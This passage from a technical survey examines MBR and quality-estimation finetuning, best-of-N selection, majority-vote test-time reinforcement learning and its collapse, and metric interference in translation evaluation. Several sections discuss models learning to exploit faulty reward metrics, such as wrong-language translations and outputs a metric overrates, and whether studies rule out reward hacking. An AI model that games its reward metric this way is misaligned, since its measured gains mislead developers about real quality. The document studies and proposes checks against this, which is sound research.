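With both checks, training improved translation according to both automatic scores and human annotators. Across 1,414 language directions, LLaMAX's spBLEU rose from 17.27 to 19.49. Its average grade from Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge given human references, rose from 57 to 67. Human annotators preferred the trained model's translations from Azerbaijani into Portuguese in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%, and the rest were ties. From English into Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the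 original in 10%.

Such checks work well against faults that a program can recognise, but they leave the metric's other weaknesses in place. A developer has to discover each exploit before writing a check for it. The checks also make mistakes, which the model may learn to exploit.

### Reinforcement learning or copying the best of 32

Liu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning on the same reward. For supervised finetuning, LLaMAX generated 32 translations of each sentence, and the one with the highest reward became the training target. The table gives averages over all translation directions, with MetricX scores computed using human references.

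| LLaMAX | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| Finetuned on the best of 32 | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |

Reinforcement learning scored higher than copying on all three metrics. Copying achieved about 70% of reinforcement learning's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gains in xCOMET and MetricX. Reinforcement learning may have improved the meaning of the translations in ways that spBLEU can't detect, or it may have adapted more closely to MetricX, which was part of the reward, and to xCOMET, which may share some of MetricX's biases. The human evaluation doesn't help to decide between these explanations because it compared reinforcement learning only with the original model.

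The experiment also doesn't show which method is safer when the reward is faulty, because both used the reward with the added checks. With MetricX alone, copying would probably have done less damage than reinforcement learning at first. The original LLaMAX wrote only 8% of its translations in the wrong language, which would have limited how many candidates had this fault. But with 32 candidates per sentence, even a fairly rare exploit has many chances to be selected.

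### An MBR term that restrains best-of-N

Best-of-N is vulnerable to a single overrated output, while MBR favours outputs that resemble the others. Jinnai and colleagues combined the two:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \left[ R(x, y) + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y_j) \right]$$

R is the score from a reward model, and the second term is the candidate's expected utility. The rule is best-of-N when β = 0 and approaches MBR as β grows. A large β means strong restraint, as in the KL penalty.

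For example, suppose a reward model wrongly scores "The shop shuts at six" at 1.0 and "The shop opens at six" at 0.9. Best-of-N picks the first sentence, which is wrong. The two sentences have expected utilities of 0.44 and 0.672, respectively, so the combined rule picks the right one when β exceeds 0.1/0.232, or about 0.43.

Jinnai and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to best-of-N didn't help in most cases. A penalty based on probability treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as unrelated outputs, while a utility metric scores them as nearly the same. The researchers also measured how far each sample's embedding lay from the centre of its group. Expected utility had a strong negative correlation with this distance, up to −0.85, while log probability had almost none. They prove that MBR picks the output closest to the whole set of samples under the Wasserstein distance,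 which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving probability between similar texts adds little to this distance.

They tested the rule on chat prompts, with 128 answers per prompt from a version of Mistral-7B. They used three reward models, with the similarity of sentence embeddings as the utility, and scored the selected answers with Eurus, a more accurate reward model. The three reward models ranked answers quite differently from Eurus, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.40. The combined rule beat both best-of-N and MBR in most settings. Its answers also had lower scores from the reward model and higher scores from Eurus, as one would expect if the MBR term was filtering out overrated answers.

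Wu and colleagues found that MBR with a dense embedder lowered AlpacaEval scores. The embedder may be more useful here because it only has to identify unusual answers, while the reward model chooses among the rest.

The combined rule also improved training data for DPO. In each pair, the rule selected the preferred answer, and the rejected answer was the one with the lowest reward. Models trained on these pairs scored higher with Eurus than models trained on pairs whose preferred answer came from best-of-N. Because the rejected answer depended on reward alone, a good answer that the reward model underrated could still be rejected. Jinnai and colleagues did not run a human evaluation, so all the evidence comes from other models.

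A developer still needs a trusted measure of quality to choose β. The best values ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the data and the reward model, but ten examples were enough to find a value that beat best-of-N. The rule also requires comparing every pair of candidates, as MBR does.

The MBR term can't distinguish an overrated answer from an unusually good one, because both differ from the other samples. On a hard question that only 3 of 128 samples answer correctly, it penalises the three correct answers. If most of the samples share a mistake, it favours answers that contain it.

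## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

MBR training can reinforce a model's errors even if the metric never makes a mistake. The pseudo-references come from a model, so a wrong output scores well whenever they contain the same error. In the shop example, 70% of the samples mention opening and 30% mention shutting. If the sign gave the closing time instead of the opening time, the utilities would stay the same, because they only measure how closely the sentences agree with one another. MBR would still pick "The shop opens at six", which would now be wrong. Training on that choice would teach the model to make its most common mistake more often.

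### Dependence on the teacher

With a fixed teacher, the result depends on how closely the teacher's samples resemble good human translations. Finkelstein and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They compared MBR finetuning with QE finetuning, which uses no pseudo-references. When their small English–German model was its own teacher, QE beat MBR on Comet20 in two of the three main comparisons, and again from German to English. With PaLM-2 as the teacher, MBR won by 63.51 to 62.34 for students that started from the base model. Switching from the self-teacher to PaLM-2 raised the score by 3.57 points for MBR but only 1.85 for QE.

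They hypothesize that the small model's samples were too unlike real translations to help as pseudo-references, and may even have hurt, while PaLM-2's samples were close enough to be useful. But PaLM-2's QE outputs scored below its greedy outputs on Comet20, so MBR may have done better because QE selection worked badly with this teacher.

Other metrics give the hypothesis mixed support. MetricX-XXL is closely related to the QE metric, so it should favour QE. QE led MBR by 82.92 to 82.29 on the small model's outputs, but MBR led by 84.73 to 84.29 on PaLM-2's outputs, as the hypothesis predicts. COMET-22 shows no such reversal among students that started from the base model and trained on 200,000 inputs. MBR led by 0.15 points with the self-teacher and by 0.11 with PaLM-2.

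Yang and colleagues warn that MBR training could amplify biases or undesirable language already present in a model, if the metric encourages agreement among translations that share the fault. They don't measure this effect. As an example, suppose an English sentence doesn't reveal a doctor's gender, and a model writes the masculine "Arzt" in 80% of its German translations and the feminine "Ärztin" in 20%. If the translations are otherwise alike and the metric gives any credit for matching gender, "Arzt" has the higher expected utility. Given enough samples, nearly every selected translation will use it, so after one round of training the model will write "Arzt" almost every time. Yang and colleagues suggest running the same checks on the finetuned model as on the original and rejecting it if it behaves worse. A developer could also add a penalty for the unwanted behaviour to the utility metric.

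### Repeated training on the model's own answers

The risk grows when the model generates new pseudo-references after each round. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose the model gives the wrong one 60% of the time and the right one 40%. With exact match as the utility (the majority-voting case), each answer's expected utility is its own probability. The KL-penalised update with β = 0.5 is then

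$$p_{\text{new}}(a) = \frac{p(a)\, e^{p(a)/0.5}}{\sum_b p(b)\, e^{p(b)/0.5}}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(gap/0.5), where the gap is the difference between the two answers' probabilities. The gap starts at 0.2, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 2.24 and the wrong answer reaches 69%. The gap is now 0.38, so the next round has a stronger effect and takes the wrong answer to 83%. A third round takes it to 95%.

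The result depends on what the developer updates between rounds. The pseudo-references can come from the current model or the original one. Either model can also be the anchor, the model from which the KL penalty measures distance. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer in each case.

| Round | Both updated | Only pseudo-references frozen | Only KL anchor frozen | Both frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
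| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 83% | 77% | 76% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 83% | 81% | 69% |
| After many rounds | 100% | 100% | 87% | 69% |

Freezing both the pseudo-references and the anchor gives every round the same problem and therefore the same solution. Freezing only the pseudo-references keeps the wrong answer's advantage at 0.2, but each round's update applies that advantage again, so the wrong answer's odds keep growing. Freezing only the anchor lets the reward for agreement grow until the penalty balances it, which in this example happens when the wrong answer's probability reaches 87%.

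The same problem arises with any metric that gives a text its top score of 1 against itself. A model's average score against its own current samples is

$$S(p) = \sum_{y}\sum_{r} p(y)\, p(r)\, u(y, r)$$

S cannot exceed 1, because it is an average of numbers that are at most 1. If the model puts all its probability on one output y*, the only remaining term is u(y*, y*) = 1, so the model gets the maximum score whatever y* is. In the shop example, the original model has an average score of 0.599. A model that always wrote "The shop shuts at six" would score 1, and so would one that always wrote "The shop opens at six".

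In the two-answer example with both updated, the agreement score S rises from 0.52 to 0.57, 0.71 and 0.90 over the three rounds, while accuracy falls from 40% to 31%, 17% and 5%. A developer who tracked only S would wrongly conclude that the model was steadily improving.

If the right answer had started at 60%, training would have raised it to 95% by the same arithmetic. The right answer doesn't need a majority of the samples to gain. If the model gives it 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer has the highest expected utility and training strengthens it.

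### Majority-vote rewards on real models

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models in much this way in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the test questions without seeing the correct answers. At each step it writes 64 solutions to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for those whose final answer matches the label and 0 for the rest.

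This reward is harsher on minority answers than exact-match MBR, which gives every answer credit in proportion to its share of the samples. With the same β and a fully optimised update, it would raise the wrong answer in the example from 60% to 92% in one round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards the information in minority answers, which can include the correct one when the model has a systematic bias.

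The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
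| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

Most of the gains are large, and they exceed what the model could gain by learning its original majority answers. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training was more than 20 points above the original model's majority-vote accuracy. The two-answer example can't produce this result because it treats a question in isolation. In a real model, training on one question can change the majority answer to another question.

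Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the problems before training and used an average of 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% with an average of 624 tokens. The original model probably failed many of these problems because it reached the limit before finishing its answer. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

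Training helped even where the vote was usually wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority answer was correct for just 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to scattered mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 100 solutions to one question, 17 give the most common wrong answer, 5 give the right answer and 78 give various other wrong answers. The 78 correctly receive a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are accurate. But all 17 rewarded solutions are wrong, and the 5 correct ones receive 0. Scattered mistakes therefore limit the damage from this question, but any improvement has to come from training on other questions.

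### Early gains and later collapse

The results are worse with longer training. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on TTRL, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a larger set of mathematics problems. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct.) At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as in the two-answer example. They tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, KL penalties and numbers of samples, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

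He and colleagues also prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 if the majority never changes and every update makes that answer more likely. To see how closely real training follows this pattern, they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using its confidence in its own output as the reward instead of a vote. Training corrected the model's greedy answer on two problems and made it wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave.

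A further test used six problems for which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong. Training on any one of these still corrected the answers to two other problems. Apparently, making the model more confident can help on questions where it already tends towards the right answer, even if it tends towards a wrong answer on the training question.

The influence can also be harmful. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems while three models trained with TTRL. Across AIME 2025 and MATH-500, accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, all of which the models could initially solve at least some of the time. The models learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before. Llama-3.2-3B did worst, losing accuracy on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, yet its average accuracy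 there rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues explain that the average hid the losses because the model became more reliable on other problems it could already solve. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve about three quarters of the problems reliably, lost accuracy on 0.8%.

On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the last third. The correct answer often lost after starting in the lead, which can't happen in the two-answer example. Perhaps training on harder problems with wrong labels changed Llama's answers to easier ones.

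Preference training can fail in the same way. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models to prefer solutions that matched the majority answer over those that didn't. They compared a modified version of this method with TTRL on five models and six benchmarks. Three of the 30 TTRL runs and two of the 30 DPO runs collapsed before the end of training. Both DPO collapses were on AIME 2025, with models that were initially right less than 1% of the time.

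A run can also make a model much less accurate without collapsing completely. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, while the modified DPO raised it to 45.3%.

### Less variety in the samples

As one answer takes over, the samples become less varied. He and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Entropy fell faster with the majority-vote reward than with a reward based on the true answers.

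When the samples lose variety, a mistake becomes hard to undo. In the two-answer example, the chance that a set of eight samples misses the right answer rises from about 2% to about 65% after three rounds. If no sample contains the right answer, even an outside checker has nothing correct to reward. If all the samples give the same answer, neither GRPO nor DPO can learn from them.

Some narrowing of the model's answers is useful because a mathematics question usually needs only one, so falling entropy can accompany success as well as failure. Zuo and colleagues describe unsuccessful runs in which entropy stayed high throughout training.

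Text is more vulnerable than a final answer, because a text metric can also reward similar wording. Majority voting lets a model keep several ways of reaching the same number. With a text metric, suppose a model splits its probability equally between "The shop opens at six" and "The store opens at six", which score 0.8 against each other. Its average agreement is 0.9, and it can raise this to 1 by always using the same sentence, without improving the meaning. By the third round, the error-marking model of Lyu and colleagues had little variety left to learn from.

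Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It typically peaked early and fell before accuracy did. With Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after the rate had fallen. But the flip rate also drops when the model settles on a correct answer, so a low rate doesn't show whether the answer it settled on is right or wrong.

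### Remedies and their measured effects

Drawing more samples doesn't correct a wrong majority. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the wrong answer wins the vote 68% of the time with 5 samples, 88% with 33 and 98% with 101. In their study of preference training, Wang and colleagues divide the errors of majority voting into those due to too few samples, which more samples reduce, and those due to the model itself preferring a wrong answer.

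Their DPO method makes smaller updates when agreement is weak, since a new set of samples might then give a different majority. With Qwen2.5-3B, this raised final accuracy on AMC from 42.0% to 45.8% and on MATH-500 from 72.3% to 73.3%. They also saved a question's solutions when all of them agreed, and training went back to those solutions if a later vote gave a different answer. This step raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%. Neither technique can detect a strong majority that is wrong, and replaying old solutions could preserve one.

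Lin and colleagues tested three other changes to TTRL, all of which use the history of the votes. They lowered the reward while a problem's majority answer kept changing. During that time, they also gave a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, which brings the reward closer to that of exact-match MBR. Finally, they skipped some updates on problems where the answers had once competed but one now dominated. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. It includes SCOPE, which weights each vote by the model's confidence in the steps of its solution (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Majority Voting*).

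| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| TTRL | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| Lower rewards for unstable votes | 27.1 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| Small rewards for minority answers | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
| Skipped updates | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| All three changes | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |
| SCOPE | 29.6 | 42.0 | 59.5 |

All three changes helped every model, and using them together helped most. With Llama, the combination also cut the share of problems that got worse, from 60.2% to 28.0%. The averages are somewhat noisy because each AIME test has only 30 questions and counts as much as MATH-500.

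Another option is to limit the training. Small datasets prevented collapse in experiments by He and colleagues, who recommend majority-vote rewards for adapting a model to a small set of questions rather than for training at scale. Freezing the samples, as the original MBR finetuning recipe does, also stops the feedback, but then training can't benefit if the votes improve. The evidence on fresh samples is mixed. Further rounds helped the chat models of Wu and colleagues but not the translation model of Finkelstein and colleagues, and the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of resampling.

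Information from outside the model can correct a wrong majority. Samples from a stronger teacher provide some, but the student will also learn any mistakes that those samples agree on. He et al. see more promise in tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, a program can run tests on code, check a formal proof, or test the solution to an integral by calculating its value at several points. In their initial experiment, training with rewards from self-verification led to sustained improvement without the collapse that followed majority-vote training.

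Few writing tasks have such a reliable check. For translation, a human reference can serve as the check, but it requires paying a translator. In experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, it worked better as a reward than agreement between samples. A QE metric costs less and can penalise a mistake that all the samples share, but the model may learn to exploit it.

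## Checking whether the finetuned model is better

A model finetuned on outputs that BLEURT selected will usually score higher on BLEURT. The rise could come from better translations or from features of the text that BLEURT overrates. The usual precaution is to test the model with a different metric, but this can also overstate the improvement, because most learned metrics are built on similar networks and trained on similar human ratings.

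In the simple model from the discussion of over-optimisation, picking the best of 32 samples raised the score by 2.93 points, of which 1.46 were real. If a second metric's errors have correlation ρ with the first metric's errors, its score rises by 1.46 × (1 + ρ). With ρ = 0, the second metric shows the real gain on average. With ρ = 0.5, it shows a gain of 2.2 points, 50% more than the real gain.

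### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines metric interference as using the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when the metric is used to choose among outputs at decoding time, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric affects the model's weights, for example when it is used to select training data or rank preference pairs. An MBR-finetuned model decoded with greedy search therefore has only indirect interference. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort evaluation more.

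They tested the direct form with Tower-v2-7B, a language model for translation, using 20 candidates per sentence. The table shows results for English-to-Chinese translation on the WMT 2023 test set. Lower MetricX scores are better.

| Decoding | COMET-22 | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
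| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Each metric's score was highest when MBR used that metric as its utility. MBR with COMET also improved xCOMET and MetricX, but lowered BLEURT slightly and chrF by 3.5 points. A developer could therefore report a gain or a loss depending on which second metric they chose.

The fall in BLEURT was an exception. With COMET as the utility, BLEURT rose in the other three directions tested, and it hardly changed with 50 candidates or a 70-billion-parameter Tower model. The chrF score fell in every case, but that doesn't prove the translations were worse, since freer wording also lowers chrF.

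LLM judges had the same problem. In Chinese-to-English translation, using Prometheus as the MBR utility raised the Prometheus score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. InstructScore, another LLM-based metric, improved slightly. With InstructScore as the utility, the Prometheus score rose to 3.66 and COMET fell again. Scores from a second LLM judge may therefore improve even when translation metrics do not.

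This matters for the chat models that Wu and colleagues trained with Prometheus and tested with GPT-4o. They compared Prometheus's MBR scores with GPT-4o's scores for the same answers from one model, and found a rank correlation of only 0.12. They conclude that their judges are unlikely to be overly biased towards GPT-4o. But noisy scores can also produce a low correlation, and the correlation doesn't show whether the small amount of agreement comes from quality or shared bias.

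### Where the scores diverge

An average over a test set doesn't show which outputs make the metrics disagree, so Pombal and colleagues looked at how COMET and chrF changed for each sentence. They began with a comparison free of interference, between the 70-billion and 7-billion-parameter Tower models, both using greedy search. The two metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the sentences.

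They then compared MBR decoding with greedy search for the smaller model, using COMET as the utility. The metrics still agreed for about 63% of the sentences, but for roughly a third COMET favoured the MBR output and chrF did not. This minority caused the disagreement in the averages. Sentences whose chrF stayed the same gained almost 2 COMET points on average. In ordinary comparisons between systems, a COMET lead of that size predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. That prediction is unreliable here because COMET rose without any change in chrF.

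Comparing COMET scores with human ratings from the 2024 WMT translation task showed the same distortion. For the same difference in human score, COMET put Tower with MBR decoding further ahead of other systems than it put GPT-4, which had not used COMET to choose its outputs.

To test indirect interference, Pombal and colleagues finetuned a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million. They chose the pairs either at random or by the highest scores on one of three QE metrics (CometKiwi, MetricX-QE or xCOMET-QE). From English into Chinese, the model that scored best on each QE metric was the one trained on pairs selected with that metric. In the other three directions, the model trained on pairs selected with CometKiwi scored best on all three, so selecting data with a metric did not always produce the best score on that metric. Filtering with CometKiwi improved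 every metric they reported, including BLEU and chrF, in all four directions.

Filtering therefore distorted the scores less than MBR decoding did, but this may not hold for MBR finetuning, which Pombal and colleagues did not test. A filter chooses among existing translations of different sentences, whereas MBR finetuning chooses among a model's own samples for the same sentence, so its choices may depend more on small differences in wording that the metric overrates.

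### Correcting the affected metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates what the affected metric's score would have been without interference. It needs no human ratings:

1. Take translations from one or more systems that did not use the affected metric, such as COMET.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
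4. Score the new system's translations with the other metrics, and use the regression model's prediction in place of the real COMET score.
5. Average the predictions over the test set and compare systems.

For example, suppose ordinary translations with certain chrF and MetricX scores average 85 on COMET. If an MBR output has the same chrF and MetricX scores but scores 88 on COMET, the method replaces the 88 with 85.

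They tested this on the 2024 WMT task, where automatic metrics ranked Tower-v2 with COMET-driven MBR decoding first in all 11 language pairs, but people did not. The table shows how well each method agreed with people when comparing Tower with other systems. The score accounts for how certain each difference is, and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

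| Method | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The correction made almost no difference across all systems and a small difference among the strong ones. The score for strong systems did not change in six of the 11 language pairs. About 60% of the average gain came from Japanese–Chinese, where agreement rose from 0.22 to 0.27 but was still very poor. Switching to xCOMET or MetricX would have been slightly worse than keeping COMET, even though COMET had chosen the outputs.

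Other versions did better. Using only reference-based metrics as inputs and training on all the other systems raised agreement over all systems to 0.8656. But Pombal and colleagues compared 18 versions on the same test data, so the best result is probably somewhat inflated by chance. Much of the improvement came from the choice of metrics, since a plain average of the rescaled reference-based scores reached 0.8457.

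A more basic limit of MINTADJUST is that the other metrics may share COMET's errors, in which case its prediction will be too high as well. If MBR brings a real improvement that only COMET can detect, the correction will remove it from the score. The test also covered only one system with direct interference. Pombal and colleagues note that there isn't enough human evaluation data to study cases such as preference training.

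### Human ratings of finetuned models

The clearest human evaluation of QE finetuning comes from the original English–German experiments. Finkelstein and colleagues hired nine professional translators to mark errors in the context of the surrounding document, using MQM, where lower scores are better.

| Model | Comet20 | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 57.79 | 1.422 |
| Base model, QE reranking | 59.21 | 1.289 |
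| Finetuned on human translations | 60.95 | 1.183 |
| Then finetuned on its own QE outputs | 61.11 | 1.099 |
| Then finetuned on PaLM-2 QE outputs | 62.35 | 1.085 |

Both QE-finetuned models started from the model trained on human translations, so the right baseline is that model's error score, 1.183. Self-training lowered the score by 0.084, which is about one fewer minor error (1 point) in every 12 segments. Using PaLM-2 as the teacher lowered it by 0.098.

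The five systems rank in the same order by Comet20 as by the translators' scores, but the gaps between them differ. QE self-training raised Comet20 by only 0.16 points, yet accounted for most of the improvement in the MQM error score. Switching to PaLM-2 added another 1.24 Comet20 points but reduced the MQM score by just 0.014. The results table has no confidence intervals, so differences this small may be noise.

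The translators did not rate any MBR-finetuned model, and Yang and colleagues ran no human evaluation of their DPO models. The TranslateGemma ratings can't isolate the effect of QE finetuning, because Google also trained those models with reinforcement learning.

Wu and colleagues asked people to judge a model trained on MBR outputs. Four volunteers each compared 60 pairs of answers to AlpacaEval prompts, shown in random order, and could call a pair equal. The study covered four comparisons with 60 prompts each, so only one person judged each pair.

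| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B model after DPO on MBR pairs, against its starting model | 28 | 26 | 6 |
| 13B model after DPO on best-of-N pairs, against its starting model | 20 | 33 | 7 |
| Llama-2-70B with MBR decoding, against greedy search | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| Llama-2-70B with best-of-N decoding, against greedy search | 13 | 36 | 11 |

The first result is strong despite the small sample. If neither model were better, a split as uneven as 28 to 6 would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 studies. For MBR decoding, a split as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur by chance in nearly a fifth of studies.

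The study shows that people, as well as GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers, but it doesn't establish that MBR pairs are better than best-of-N pairs for training. Nobody compared the models trained on each directly, and the difference between their results could be due to chance. The MBR-trained model also wrote longer answers, and the volunteers' choices, unlike the AlpacaEval scores, weren't corrected for length. Wu and colleagues say that the study rules out reward hacking in their experiments, but 60 prompts are weak evidence for that claim.

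### Human ratings of the outputs behind the training

Ratings of MBR decoding give indirect evidence about finetuning, because the student learns to imitate MBR outputs. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested a stronger model and reached a less favourable result than the 2022 Google study of expert ratings.

In one study, researchers generated 128 candidate translations per input with Gemini 1.0 Pro and had raters mark MQM errors for 400 segments in each of six language pairs. MBR decoding or QE reranking with a single metric was generally no better than greedy search, and sometimes significantly worse. MBR with MetricX was worse from Chinese into English, as was QE reranking with MetricX-QE from English into Malayalam.

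Automatic scores often moved in the opposite direction from human ratings. Reranking with MetricX-QE raised the average xCOMET-XXL score over 14 language pairs from 82.3 to 84.4 and the average CometKiwi23-XXL score from 76.8 to 78.3, although raters judged the outputs worse than greedy ones. Average COMET-22 fell from 85.2 to 84.4 and BLEURT from 77.3 to 75.6, so some learned metrics did reflect the decline, but a developer who tested only with xCOMET would have missed it.

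In one example, a customer asks in Chinese whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave this translation 11 error points and the greedy translation 1, but the MBR translation had the better MetricX score.

In Chinese user reviews, MBR with MetricX reduced fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but increased accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains from MBR came largely from better fluency and style. Modern language models are already fluent, so they gain less from MBR and the metric's mistakes matter more. If this is right, finetuning a strong model on MBR outputs from a single metric could make its translations less accurate.

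Kovacs and colleagues got better results by combining metrics. For each input, they ranked the 128 candidates separately by each of several learned and word-matching metrics, then chose the candidate with the best average rank. Raters found this significantly better than greedy search overall, and it was the best method in five of the six language pairs. They didn't train a model on these outputs, but the method could produce a training set in the same way as ordinary MBR.

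The evidence has two weaknesses. Only one person rated each translation, although the same person rated all the candidates for a given source. The raters also didn't see MBR outputs chosen by BLEURT, the metric used in most of the finetuning experiments. Kovacs and colleagues compared BLEURT's scores with the ratings they had and did not expect BLEURT to do much better.

The WMT organisers warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use MBR or QE reranking. The official ranking will come from human ratings. The organisers combined trained metrics with two LLM judges, partly to reduce this bias, but some teams had already used the same judging method as a reward.

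Their scores for Egyptian Arabic show how far the types of metric can diverge. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first, with 0.388 on xCOMET against 0.267 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT-4.1 judge scored Shy-hunyuan-MT lower than Gemini, at 75.0 against 84.5. These scores can't show which system people would prefer.

Human ratings from that year's metrics task support the organisers' concern. COMET-22's scores agreed better with the ratings when Lavie and colleagues left out the systems probably trained with COMET or MetricX.

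### A test for a finetuned model

The test should compare the finetuned model with its starting model, using the same low-compute decoding method for both, on inputs not used for training or for choosing settings such as β. A third model, finetuned on greedy outputs for the same training inputs, helps separate the effect of MBR selection from the effect of extra training.

The training metric can show whether the student has learned from its teacher, which is how Finkelstein and colleagues use it. Judging quality requires metrics from unrelated families, chosen before anyone sees the results. In Pombal and colleagues' English–Chinese data, BLEURT's scores for translations of the same sentence had a correlation of 0.75 with COMET's, 0.66 with chrF's and 0.42 with MetricX-QE's, so COMET is a weak check on a model trained with BLEURT. A low correlation alone doesn't make a metric a good check,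 since random scores would have a correlation of zero.

It also helps to know which errors a metric detects. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that the standard WMT test of metrics rewards sensitivity to accuracy more than sensitivity to fluency. On that test, one large version of CometKiwi beat a version of MetricX, but the order reversed when the researchers balanced the two qualities. Since Kovacs and colleagues found that MBR could improve fluency while reducing accuracy, a metric that puts more weight on accuracy is a useful second check.

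A developer can next compare the two models' outputs for each input and count how often the training metric rises while an unrelated metric falls. The same count for two models that never used the training metric provides a baseline. If the share is much higher for the finetuned model, that suggests interference. Reading the outputs on which the metrics disagree can then show whether they contain freer wording or real mistakes.

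Simple programs can catch failures that don't show up in an average score. They can compare output lengths, identify each output's language, and count repeated phrases, copied source text and identical outputs for different inputs. These checks would have caught the hotel reviews that Yan and colleagues found and the wrong-language translations in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

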